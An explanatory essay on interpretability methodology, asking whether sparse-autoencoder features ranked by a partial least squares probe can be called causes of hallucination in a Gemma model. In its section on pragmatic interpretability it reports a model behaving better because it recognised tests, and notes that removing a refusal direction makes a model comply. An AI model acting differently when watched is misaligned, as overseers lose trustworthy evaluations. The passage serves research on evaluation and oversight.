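# Can collinear interpretability features be read as causes of model behaviour?

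## Features, probes and the difference between predicting and causing

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it computes long lists of numbers called internal activations, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability study to explain what the model does. One common method breaks the activations into thousands of features, labels each one in ordinary language, such as "legal terms" or "expressions of doubt", and looks for features that accompany a given behaviour. For example, researchers can fit a linear formula that uses the active features to predict how much a model will hallucinate, meaning produce fluent text that nothing supports. The features that count most in the formula help predict hallucination, but they may not cause it.

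Calling features "drivers" of a behaviour is a causal claim, but a fitted formula only describes a statistical relationship. A formula can most easily predict behaviour without identifying its causes when the features rise and fall together, because many different formulas then predict equally well. Chemometrics, the branch of chemistry that fits statistical models to measurements such as spectra, has worked with this kind of data for decades. Interpretability researchers have now used its standard tool, partial least squares regression.

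### The residual stream and the sparse autoencoder

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. For every token in the text the model holds a vector, and each layer changes that vector by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

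where $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. (The equation leaves out a normalisation step.) The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the part called the MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, transforms each token's vector separately. The running total is the residual stream. Since every layer only adds to it, whatever an early layer puts in stays available to all the later ones unless one of them cancels it. A single piece of information can therefore reach the output by many routes.

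The individual neurons of such a network are hard to read, because one neuron often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much smaller network that researchers train afterwards to rewrite the activations in more readable units. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer vector $z$, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from $z$:

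$$z = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i + b.$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps every $z_i$ at zero or above. Each coordinate $i$ is one feature, $z_i$ is how active the feature is on this token, and $d_i$ is the feature's direction, the vector that the decoder adds in proportion to $z_i$. There are usually far more features than coordinates in the activation vector. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) expanded the 768 coordinates of an image model into 49,152 features. They later used features of this kind to predict hallucination in a small Gemma model.

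Training minimises a loss with two terms,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to exactly zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the training gives up for sparsity. Barez and colleagues mention that the autoencoder could lower the penalty without reducing the number of active features, by shrinking all the $z_i$ and lengthening all the $d_i$ to match. Implementations usually prevent this by holding every $d_i$ at length one. Newer variants enforce sparsity in other ways, for example by keeping only the $k$ largest activations, but they still have an encoder, a decoder and sparse features.

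The copy is never perfect. The difference, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$, is the reconstruction error, and it matters for any causal claim because the language model itself runs on $x$, error included. If the model relies on something in $\varepsilon$, no feature contains it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that interpretability claims should be stated in the language of causal inference, cite work by Engels and others that found substantial variation in activations that the features fail to capture. They add that several sparse decompositions can reach nearly the same loss, so a low loss does not single out one set of features. The objective also contains no term for meaning or behaviour.

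Training therefore identifies a feature only by a number, and somebody has to name it. Researchers usually collect the passages on which the feature is most active and ask a person, or more often another language model, what they have in common. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that this describes when a feature is active but not what effect it has downstream. They tested separately which input tokens each feature's encoder column aligns with and which output tokens its decoder direction makes more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, many early-layer features matched input tokens and almost none matched output tokens. By the final layer, more than half matched output tokens and a negligible share matched input tokens. So the label "dates" could accurately describe the text that activates a feature and still be a poor guide to the feature's effect. The label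 is a weakly tested hypothesis, since Joshi and colleagues cite a finding by Heap and others that automatic labels can score highly even on random structure.

The definition of "feature" can already assume a causal role. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. Joshi and colleagues use the word for any subspace of the representation and leave its meaning to further evidence, so a coordinate of a sparse autoencoder is a feature as soon as training ends. The second definition is safer for judging a causal claim because the first assumes part of what the claim has to establish.

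### Probes and the two meanings of hallucination

A probe is a separate predictor that researchers fit to a model's activations. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) sets out the recipe. Run the finished network on a set of inputs and record the activations at one layer. Attach to each input a label for the property of interest, which need not be anything the network was trained on. Then fit a simple model, often a linear one, that predicts the label from the activations. The network itself does not change at any point. With features as the inputs, a linear probe has the form

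$$\hat{y} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \beta_2 z_2 + \dots + \beta_m z_m ,$$

where each regression coefficient $\beta_i$ is the amount by which the prediction moves when feature $i$ goes up by one unit and all the others stay put. The data for the fit form a feature table, with one row per example and one column per feature.

For a probe of hallucination, $y$ is a hallucination score, and its meaning depends on the task. In summarisation, it measures how far a summary departs from the source text, which Suresh and colleagues rated from 0 to 1 with an automatic judge, HHEM-2.1. By this standard, a summary counts as hallucinated if it adds a true fact missing from the source, but not if it repeats the source's mistakes. In question answering, answers are instead compared with an answer key. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, where an error is a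 wrong choice. Features that predict unfaithful summaries may not predict wrong answers, so a claim about "hallucination features" should specify the task.

A probe that does well on unseen examples shows that the activations contain information about a property in a form that a simple formula can pick up, but not that the model uses that information. *Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), describes studies that tested whether models use such information and reached different conclusions. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe's gradients to adjust a network's representations, measured the effect on the network's own performance, and concluded that probes can find features a model uses. Elazar and colleagues removed from the representations whatever their probes had picked up, and found that how well a property could be probed did not correspond to how much the model's performance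 depended on it.

### Collinearity

Suppose one feature is active on legal vocabulary and another on very long sentences, and a study's documents are contracts and news stories. The contracts have both legal words and long sentences and the news stories have neither, so the two features' columns in the feature table are nearly identical. Features are collinear when one column can be predicted closely from the others.

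Suppose also that summaries of the contracts contain more hallucinations. A probe can put its whole coefficient on the legal feature, put it all on the sentence feature, or split it evenly. It can also give one feature a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one that nearly cancels it. If the two columns are exact copies, all these formulas give the same prediction for every document, and more data of the same kind can't distinguish them. If the columns are nearly copies, the coefficients depend on the few documents where they differ, so chance affects them heavily. Whichever coefficients the probe learns, the model may be sensitive to long sentences and unaffected by legal words. The predictions are sound in every case, but they don't show how to divide the credit between the two features.

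Collinearity can also cause problems earlier, inside the autoencoder. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, if two true features always occur together in the training activations, no training objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. The feature table may then have a single column for two distinct quantities in the model. The same problem affects labels. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, if the honest texts in a comparison are also the formal ones, a feature that correlates with them could be labelled either "honesty" or "formality".

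### Three questions about one feature

*The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* describes Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. Association, written $P(y \mid x)$, concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as a disease from a symptom. Intervention, written $P(y \mid do(x))$, concerns what happens if we act, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. Here $do(x)$ means that somebody set $x$ from outside rather than merely observing it. Counterfactuals concern a case that has already happened, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache. They are written $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, the probability that the outcome would have been $y$ under $x$, given that we in fact saw $x'$ and $y'$.

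Now take a feature labelled "financial figures" in a model that summarises company reports.

- Are summaries less faithful when the feature is more active? The feature table and the hallucination scores answer this without anyone touching the model.
- If researchers hold the feature at zero while the model runs, do its summaries become more faithful on average? Somebody has to make the edit and generate the summaries again.
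- One summary invented a profit figure. Would the model have left it out had the feature been zero on that run?

The second and third questions can have different answers. Holding the feature at zero might remove an invented figure from some summaries and add one to just as many others. The average effect would then be zero, even though the feature affected each of those summaries.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* presents the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which states roughly that data at one level almost always leaves questions at higher levels unanswered. This holds however much data there is, so adding rows to a table of associations is generally not enough to answer a causal question.

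Interpretability papers still often blur the levels. Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level each method could support with the level the wording implied. Between 47 and 54 per cent of the claims could be read as going beyond their evidence, depending on how conventional phrases such as "the circuit" were treated. This estimate needs some caution because language models did most of the grading and agreed only moderately with one another. The coding scheme also treated hedged claims as if they were unhedged, so the estimate reflects how a hurried reader might take the sentences rather than what the researchers believed.

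Counterfactuals, the third level, are hard to test in medicine because nobody can return a patient to the moment before the aspirin, but they are easier to test in language models. With sampling switched off (a "temperature" of zero), a model is, at least approximately, a fixed function from prompt to output. Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, notes that everyone then agrees that running the model on a different prompt shows what it would have written for that prompt. He discusses only changes to the prompt, but the reasoning seems to apply to a changed feature too, since the same prompt and parameters leave nothing hidden about the original run. Joshi and colleagues hold that most experiments that edit activations reach only the second level, because a counterfactual needs an explicit model of what stays fixed. For a single deterministic run, the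 network arguably is that model. Their objection is stronger when the claim is about a concept such as "financial figures", which does not appear in the network's equations.

Most deployed systems sample their outputs at random, which makes the third question harder to define precisely. Beckers would run the changed prompt many times and report the spread of outputs. Chatzi et al. and Ravfogel et al., whose method he criticises, instead tie the new run to the random draw behind the original one, which makes outputs close to the original more likely. For the invented profit figure, the first approach gives the probability that a new run with the changed prompt would contain it, while the second comes closer to determining whether that particular summary would still have contained it.

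### Confounding when nothing is hidden

Confounding is the usual reason that association misleads. If smoking leads people to drink more coffee and also causes lung cancer, coffee drinking will be correlated with lung cancer even if coffee is harmless. In epidemiology, the worst confounders are the ones nobody measured. A neural network has none of these, because a researcher can record every number in it and change any of them. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, call such networks "completely closed and controlled systems".

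Confounding remains a problem because a probe does not use that access, only the feature table and the hallucination scores. All the features at one layer and token position are computed from the same activation vector $x$ in a single step, so none of them causes another, and any correlation between them comes from what $x$ contains. Suppose that $x$ carries some quantity that makes the model invent figures. A feature that merely tracks this quantity will predict invented figures, even if the quantity affects the output through a different feature, through the reconstruction error, or through other token positions that received it at an earlier layer. Joshi and colleagues describe the same pattern for refusals, where a concept in earlier layers could affect both the activations under study and whether the model refuses.

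An appendix by Geiger and colleagues contains a network small enough to check by hand. It takes three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three internal units:

$$u_1 = i + j, \qquad u_2 = i + j + k, \qquad u_3 = k .$$

The output is the sum of the three units weighted by 0, 1 and 0, so it equals $u_2$. A probe can read $i + j$ perfectly from the first unit and $k$ perfectly from the third, but neither unit affects the output. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. It stays 6 even if the first unit is set to 100.

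If the digits are random and independent, $u_1$ has a correlation of about 0.82 with the output. A linear probe that uses only $u_1$ and $u_3$ predicts the output without error, with a regression coefficient of exactly 1 on each, even though changing either unit would not affect the output. When the probe uses all three units, they are perfectly collinear, because $u_2 = u_1 + u_3$ in every row. One formula puts a coefficient of 1 on $u_2$ and 0 on the others, another puts 1 on $u_1$ and $u_3$ and 0 on $u_2$, and any weighted average of the two predicts the output equally well. Nothing in the table shows that only the first formula describes the network, but editing the units one at a time would show it in three runs.

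A real autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, many of which may act only in combination, and every edit means generating and judging new text. Fitting a probe first is practical because testing all these edits would take so much work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that probes should only supply hypotheses about which parts of a network might be causally linked to a concept, for interventions to confirm or reject. It also says that correlation alone may sometimes be enough, provided it holds on the data where people will use the probe. Such a correlation is enough for an alarm that flags risky summaries, but someone who wants to reduce hallucination by switching a feature off needs to know whether the feature causes it.

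## A claim to judge: ten features said to drive hallucination

Suresh and colleagues tried both uses in a study presented at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They fitted a probe that flags articles a model is likely to summarise badly, then switched off the ten features that mattered most to the probe. Their claims range from a modest one about prediction to a strong one about what drives hallucination.

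Most of the study concerns inputs with little or no structure, such as random noise and shuffled text. As the researchers scrambled the input, more features became active, mainly in the middle layers. They suggest that a model given such input imposes meanings that aren't there, which they call "conceptual wandering". They ran the hallucination experiment to try to connect this idea to mistakes in a model's output.

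### From 1,006 articles to a probe

Suresh and colleagues studied Gemma 2B-IT, a small Google language model with roughly two billion parameters and extra training in following instructions. They had it summarise 1,006 articles from the Vectara hallucination leaderboard, a public ranking of models by how faithfully they summarise. They instructed Gemma to rely only on the passage and to summarise its core information concisely. They set the temperature to zero so that each article had one fixed summary, and scored each summary with the judge HHEM-2.1.

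They also recorded Gemma's residual stream on the articles at layers 1, 7, 11, 13 and 18. For each of these layers they used an existing sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features. An autoencoder produces a separate activation for every feature on every token, but the probe needs one number per feature per article, so they kept the highest:

$$x_{aj} = \max_{t}\, z_j(a,t),$$

where $z_j(a,t)$ is the activation of feature $j$ on token $t$ of article $a$.

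The resulting feature table has 1,006 rows and 16,384 columns. With about sixteen times as many columns as rows, an ordinary linear regression can usually reproduce every score exactly in infinitely many ways. Suresh and his co-authors instead used partial least squares (PLS), which first compresses the columns into a few components chosen for their covariance with the score. They used four components and fitted a separate probe for each layer.

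Everything in the table comes from the article, not the summary, so the probe makes its prediction before Gemma starts writing. That is convenient for an alarm, but it means the probe can only learn which articles Gemma summarises badly. It has no information about which sentence of a summary will go wrong.

### How well the probe predicted

The researchers tested the probes with ten-fold cross-validation. They split the articles into ten parts, fitted a probe on nine of them, predicted the scores in the tenth, and repeated this until every part had served once as the test. Layer 11 gave the best predictions, with a coefficient of determination of 0.271. This measure compares the probe's squared errors with those from predicting the average score $\bar{h}$ for every article:

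$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_a (h_a - \hat{h}_a)^2}{\sum_a (h_a - \bar{h})^2}.$$

A perfect probe would reach 1, and always guessing the average gives about 0. At 0.271, the probe's typical error (root mean square) is only about 15 per cent smaller than the error from always guessing the average. The probe was right 73.0 per cent of the time on the easier question of whether a summary would score above or below the median, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points across the ten parts. So the features help predict a summary's score, but they leave most of the variation between summaries unexplained.

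At layer 18 the probe could not predict the scores above chance. Suresh and colleagues take this as a sign that conceptual wandering happens in the middle layers and that later layers mostly don't take part. That seems too strong, because the probe used only activations on the article's tokens, whereas layer 18 also processes every token of the summary as Gemma writes it. Layer 18 is Gemma 2B's last layer, so an article token's activation after it is used only to predict the article's next token, and no later layer can carry it into the summary. The probe's failure is therefore weak evidence about what layer 18 does while Gemma is writing.

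In an appendix, the researchers applied the same approach to question answering and compared it with existing ways of detecting hallucination. They measured performance as AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, which is 50 per cent for a detector that guesses.

| Benchmark and scoring rule | Best existing method | Probe at layer 1 | Probe at layer 11 |
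|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, written answers (BLEU) | 53.9 (EigenScore) | 59.4 | 60.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (one correct answer) | 50.0 (energy score) | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| TriviaQA (exact match) | 68.9 (lexical similarity) | 66.3 | 70.8 |
| CoQA (exact match) | 66.4 (lexical similarity) | 52.9 | 53.9 |

They conclude that their approach significantly outperforms the established methods on every dataset except CoQA. Its lead on TriviaQA is 1.9 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either method across the ten parts. The probe's lead is clearer on TruthfulQA, but the established methods barely beat guessing there.

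CoQA is an important exception because its questions are about a passage included in the prompt, which makes it the closest of these tasks to summarisation. The probe was hardly better than chance on it. Lexical similarity, which measures how much the wording of several answers to the same question overlaps, beat the probe by 12.5 points. EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal states vary across several answers, reached 62.3. Both methods have the advantage of using generated answers, while the probe uses only the prompt. Still, lexical similarity would be a better choice than the probe for CoQA when it is practical to generate answers before judging them.

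The layer 1 results also count slightly against the idea of wandering in the middle layers. On TruthfulQA, the probe did about as well at layer 1 as at layer 11, even though a transformer has done little more after one layer than register the words and some of their context. Much of what the probe picked up may have been the subject of the question. On TriviaQA, however, the probe scored 4.5 points higher at layer 11 than at layer 1.

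### Switching off ten features

For the intervention, Suresh and colleagues ranked the features in the layer 11 probe by VIP (variable importance in projection), which summarises a feature's squared weights over the four components. They took the ten highest and set them to zero as Gemma processed the prompt. (It isn't quite clear from their description whether the edit also covered the tokens of the summary.)

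Putting the autoencoder's edited copy into the model would also have introduced its reconstruction error, so the researchers added the original error back in. If $T$ is the set of ten features, the activation $x$ becomes

$$x' = \Big(\hat{x} - \sum_{i \in T} z_i d_i\Big) + (x - \hat{x}) = x - \sum_{i \in T} z_i d_i .$$

The copy $\hat{x}$ cancels out, so the edit removes exactly what the ten features contributed and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The autoencoder's inaccuracy therefore can't explain a change in the summaries.

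They report that the mean hallucination score fell from 0.91 to 0.72 for the quarter of the articles whose summaries had scored highest, 252 in all. The new score is still high, but the drop is large for an edit to ten features out of 16,384.

Three sample summaries give some idea of what changed. For an article about a review of care for older people in Wales, Gemma's original summary gave a completion date and called the review the first of its kind, neither of which was in the article. After suppression, the summary stated only what the review was about and who was leading it, and its score fell by 0.95. For an article about a schoolboy with a rare blood cancer, the original summary was a single sentence about staying positive in adversity, which the researchers fault for being vague and leaving out the illness. After suppression, the summary described the boy's illness and his following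 on social media, and its score fell by 0.74. The score can therefore fall whether a summary becomes less detailed or more detailed. The study did not measure how informative the summaries were overall.

Several other things are missing:

- The researchers report no run in which they suppressed ten other features, whether chosen at random or by a different ranking.
- They give no result for the remaining 754 articles, whose summaries the edit might have made worse.
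- They don't mention setting any articles aside when they chose the ten features, so the articles that tested the suppression apparently also helped to select it.
- They call the drop significant but give no statistical test or margin of error for it.
- They don't name the ten features, so nobody can judge from the study whether the labels make sense as sources of hallucination.

They also picked the 252 summaries for their high scores, so the results could partly reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when measured again. But they have published their code, and the model is small enough that other researchers could run the missing comparisons with fairly little compute.

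### Predicting, changing and driving

The prediction claim is that features at layer 11 help predict which articles Gemma will summarise unfaithfully. This requires accuracy on unseen articles, which the cross-validation demonstrates, at least for this model, this prompt and articles of this kind. The claim can hold even if Gemma doesn't use the features or their labels are wrong.

The suppression claim is that setting the ten features to zero changes Gemma's summaries and makes them more faithful. Only an intervention can support this, and the researchers carried one out. The temperature was zero, so a second run without the edit should have produced the same summaries. The edit therefore caused the changes. It is still uncertain whether the improvement depended on these ten features in particular, and whether it extends beyond the worst summaries.

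In a figure caption, Suresh and colleagues describe the ten features as "primary drivers of hallucination" identified by the PLS model. They use similar words in the appendix, adding "according to the PLS model". That qualification doesn't help much, because a PLS model, like any other probe, can't show which features Gemma uses.

Calling these features "primary drivers" of hallucination means that they affect it, and that they affect it more than other features do. The ranking can't establish either point. The suppression test is evidence about whether the ten features have an effect as a group, but nobody compared that effect with the effect of any other feature.

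In the main text, the researchers use more accurate wording than "drivers". They introduce the selected features as the ones that "have the most influence on the hallucination score predictions", which is a claim about the probe and is reasonable as long as VIP is a good measure of influence. A few lines later they call the features "hallucination-associated", which is also fair. Calling them "drivers" makes a causal claim, but the shift is easy to miss because only one word changes.

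Mila, the Quebec institute where the researchers work, used still stronger language in its public summary, *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*. The summary describes "culprit" activations and has a section headed "Ready for deployment". It correctly says that the experiments "causally intervene" in the model. But "culprit" suggests that a particular invention in a particular summary would not have occurred without the feature. Checking that would require suppressing one feature at a time and seeing whether that invention still appears. Before deploying the edit, an operator would also want to know how it affects the three quarters of summaries that had lower scores to begin with.

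### Estimands and equivalence classes

Joshi and colleagues offer two terms that make these distinctions easier to apply. An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence can't distinguish. They call an estimand identifiable when it has the same value for every hypothesis in a class and differs between classes, so the evidence is enough to determine its value even if it isn't enough to determine which hypothesis is true.

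For the prediction claim, the estimand is the probe's accuracy on new articles. If two probes rank the features quite differently but predict equally well, the data give no basis for choosing between them. This doesn't matter for the prediction claim, because both probes have the same accuracy.

For the suppression claim, the estimand is an average effect over all the articles that matter to the user:

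$$\Delta_T = \mathbb{E}_a\big[\,h(a) - h(a;\, do(z_T = 0))\,\big],$$

where $h(a)$ is the ordinary hallucination score for article $a$ and the second term is the score with the ten features held at zero. In the worst quarter, the estimate is 0.19. If the edit left the average score of the other 754 summaries unchanged, the effect over all 1,006 would be about 0.05. If it raised their average by a little over 0.06, the overall effect would be nil. Nothing in the published results excludes this.

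Let $\Delta_j$ be the effect of suppressing feature $j$ alone. Calling ten features the primary drivers roughly means that their effects are the largest of the 16,384. The claim therefore depends on many separate effects, but the experiment measured only one combined effect. That result is compatible with one feature producing the whole drop while the other nine did nothing, or with the suppression of a few features increasing hallucination while the suppression of the rest reduced it by more. Suppressing features outside the ten might also have reduced hallucination as much, especially if those features are correlated with the ten. These possibilities all lie in one equivalence class, but the features that count as drivers differ between them.

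Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, however carefully, but a magnet shows the difference at once. Similarly, more articles would give a more precise estimate of the probe's accuracy but would not show what each feature does. Suppressing the features separately would begin to distinguish the hypotheses.

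They also distinguish two ways in which a claim can exceed its evidence, and the caption is an example of both. The first is a mismatch of levels, where the evidence is the wrong kind for the claim, as with the VIP ranking. The second is an identification gap, which can remain even when the evidence is the right kind. Suppression is an intervention, which a causal claim needs, but the result of this one is compatible with too many explanations. Researchers who notice only the mismatch may think that adding any ablation experiment is enough to support the claim.

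### A survey of similar claims

Claims like the caption's are common. In the survey by Joshi and colleagues, about half of the claims could be read as going beyond their evidence. Most of these were one level too high (41.1 per cent of all the claims), typically because researchers had intervened on a component and then called it "the circuit" for a task. Another 12.4 per cent were two levels too high, as when researchers reported a probe's success by saying that the model "encodes" something. The rate of overclaiming was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, which suggests that lack of space isn't the reason.

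A claim's level depended heavily on its verb. "Predicts" and "is decodable from" counted as association, "influences" and "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes", "controls" and "is responsible for" as the highest level. This method is crude. Seven language models applied the same rules to the same claims, and the share they marked as too strong ranged from 34 to 66 per cent. The researchers also classify "encodes" inconsistently, putting it on the highest level in their coding rules but treating "X encodes Y" as a claim about association in their checklist for writing better claims.

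The caption in the Gemma study shows how much such choices matter. "Drives" isn't among the verbs listed, but it falls somewhere between "influences" and "is responsible for". The claim is one or two levels too high if it rests on the VIP ranking, but may be only one level too high, or not too high at all, if it rests on the suppression test. So the exact percentage in the survey shouldn't carry much weight, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it as evidence that the findings are unreliable. They mention an unnamed paper whose wording was stronger than its method strictly allowed, but whose results several groups replicated.

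Their checklist is more useful for judging a single study. It asks researchers to state what they measured, the levels of their method and their claim, which alternatives they have not ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and where the result applies. For the Gemma study, a caption that met the checklist would be duller than the original but clearer about what happened. It might read: "Setting the ten features with the highest VIP at layer 11 to zero lowered the mean hallucination score of the 252 worst summaries from 0.91 to 0.72. We did not test other sets of features."

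### Is it enough that the method works?

Someone running a summarisation service might reply that if suppressing ten features makes summaries more faithful, the service improves whether or not it is accurate to call those features drivers of hallucination.

A serious argument supports this reply. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, explains why the team no longer aims for a near-complete account of how networks compute. The team prefers to measure progress on proxy tasks, which are concrete tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to zero, largely because it had become good at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a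 direction associated with this awareness from the activations, misaligned behaviour returned at a rate of roughly 8 per cent. The researchers had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what was happening inside the model, but subtracting it made the test informative again.

Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the task. Several internal explanations may account for the success, and some would fail on the real goal. To trust the method on that goal, researchers need evidence that rules those explanations out, which brings back the question of identifiability. Joshi and colleagues cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when somebody paraphrases the question, and probes on sparse autoencoder features that fail on new kinds of data.

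Google DeepMind reports a similar experience with probes. Its researchers had expected a probe built on a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but mostly it didn't. They concluded that they should have tested autoencoders on real tasks sooner, instead of refining measures of reconstruction and sparsity. They also warn that optimising too hard for a proxy can be misleading. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions of lying could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss real deception. To guard against this, they recommend continuing to test on different data.

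In practice, both groups would ask for many of the same experiments. Joshi and colleagues believe that causal analysis can tell researchers in advance which changes in the data will break a method, but they acknowledge that nobody has validated this prospectively. Until somebody does, the pragmatic position on the suppression claim seems right. If the edit lowered hallucination on new articles without harming good summaries, it would be worth using even if nobody knew why it worked.

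The Gemma study doesn't yet meet that standard either. Google DeepMind recommends trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only when those fail. Here that would mean comparing the suppression with, say, a reworded prompt, but the researchers compared it only with an unedited run.

The driver claim is about particular features, so an edit's usefulness can't establish it. The DeepMind team allows for such claims if they lead to predictions that could turn out wrong. Its example is the claim that a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. If so, removing that direction should make the model comply. Similarly, if the ten features are the primary drivers of hallucination, removing them should reduce it more than removing ten others would, and a pragmatist would want to see that comparison too.

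In the group's next study, *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) rely less on individual features. They cite evidence that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting weights learn different features. They therefore mostly use measures of the whole autoencoder, such as the number of active features and the size of the reconstruction error, and they state that their framework doesn't need individual features to be consistent or interpretable. They still pick out the 100 features most correlated with the success of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

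## Building the feature table and measuring its collinearity

A probe can rank only the columns of its feature table, so its results depend partly on how researchers build that table. Before fitting the probe, they pick a layer, decide which tokens to include, reduce hundreds of activations per article to one number per feature, and rescale or drop some columns. These choices affect which features look important, and some also make features correlate when nothing in the language model links them.

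### Layer, tokens and pooling

Each layer has its own autoencoder, so researchers can't use a probe fitted at layer 11 to compare that layer's features with those at layer 7, even if both layers carry the same information. Researchers often pick the layer where prediction works best. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) reports that this is often a middle layer, as it was for Gemma. But the layer where a property is easiest to predict may not be the layer where it most affects the model's behaviour.

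The choice of tokens determines when the probe can be used. Suresh and colleagues used only the article's tokens, so a probe could warn of a mistake before the model responds. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, recorded individual neurons in a newer Gemma model on the model's answers. Their table can contain signs of a mistake as the model makes it, but a probe that relies on those signs can't warn of the mistake beforehand.

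Pooling is the step that reduces a feature's activations on many tokens to one number. For feature $j$ on an article $a$ with $T$ tokens, the common versions are

$$x^{\text{last}}_{aj} = z_j(a,T), \qquad x^{\text{mean}}_{aj} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_j(a,t), \qquad x^{\text{max}}_{aj} = \max_t z_j(a,t).$$

*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes the trade-offs between using the last token's activation, the mean across tokens and the maximum. The last token is the only one whose activation can reflect the whole text. The mean dilutes a signal that is present on only a few tokens, while the maximum preserves it but is more sensitive to outliers. In the paper's tests, the last token worked best for environmental content, and the maximum worked best for social and governance content.

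The choice of pooling method can make a large difference. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), which pooled whole activation vectors from Qwen2.5-14B, mean pooling gave 85.4 per cent accuracy on a banking task, compared with 34.5 per cent for the last token. For predicting the next token, the last token reached 91.0 per cent and the mean only 53.9. *Follow the Features* (2026), which pooled autoencoder features to choose training examples, found only a small advantage for the last token over the mean. No method is best in general, and pooling the same activations differently can produce different rankings. For example, a feature that is strongly active on a single token of a long article has a high maximum but a mean close to zero.

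### Maximum pooling and text length

The Gemma study used the maximum, which has a side effect that is easy to derive. Suppose a feature is active on any given token with probability $p$, regardless of what the other tokens are. The chance that it is active somewhere in an article of $T$ tokens is

$$P(x^{\text{max}} > 0 \mid T) = 1 - (1-p)^T .$$

A feature active on one token in a thousand has an 18 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a 200-token article and a 63 per cent chance in a 1,000-token one. The expected maximum activation also grows with length, because a longer article has more chances to contain an unusually high value.

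Now take two such features that have nothing to do with each other. Their covariance over articles has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j \mid T)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[x_i \mid T],\, \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid T]\big).$$

The first part is zero, because the features are unrelated among articles of the same length. The second is positive, because both expected values rise with $T$. Suppose the table records only whether each feature was active at all. If half the articles have 200 tokens and half have 1,000, the two columns have a correlation of 0.21. If the longer articles have 2,000 tokens instead, the correlation is 0.47.

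Thousands of columns can share a correlation as small as 0.21. If a table had a thousand features like these, the number of them active in an article would correlate with its length at more than 0.99. So if long articles are harder to summarise, a probe can predict hallucination by adding up many features that each reflect length a little. The ranking would then favour features that are active about once per article, whatever they mean, because very common features are active in every article and very rare ones in almost none. Real features tend to be active in bursts, which makes the effect weaker than calculated here but doesn't eliminate it.

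Suresh and colleagues describe no control for article length. The simplest check would be to fit a probe on the token count alone and see how much of the $R^2$ of 0.271 it reproduces. Another is to calculate the correlation between two features with length held constant,

$$r_{ij \cdot T} = \frac{r_{ij} - r_{iT}\, r_{jT}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{iT}^2)(1-r_{jT}^2)}} ,$$

where $r_{iT}$ is the correlation of feature $i$ with length. In the example with 200 and 1,000 tokens, each feature has a correlation of 0.46 with length. The product of the two is 0.21, so the corrected correlation is zero. Researchers can also compare only articles of similar length. If long articles really do make Gemma hallucinate, these controls will make the probe less accurate, but then the finding is about length, not about ten particular features.

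An appendix to the Gemma study gives another reason to try a one-number baseline. On images, where the number of tokens is fixed, the researchers predicted a vision model's mistakes from the number of active features alone. The AUC was 64.8 per cent, against 64.5 per cent for a PLS model that used the full pattern of features. They don't report this comparison for the summaries.

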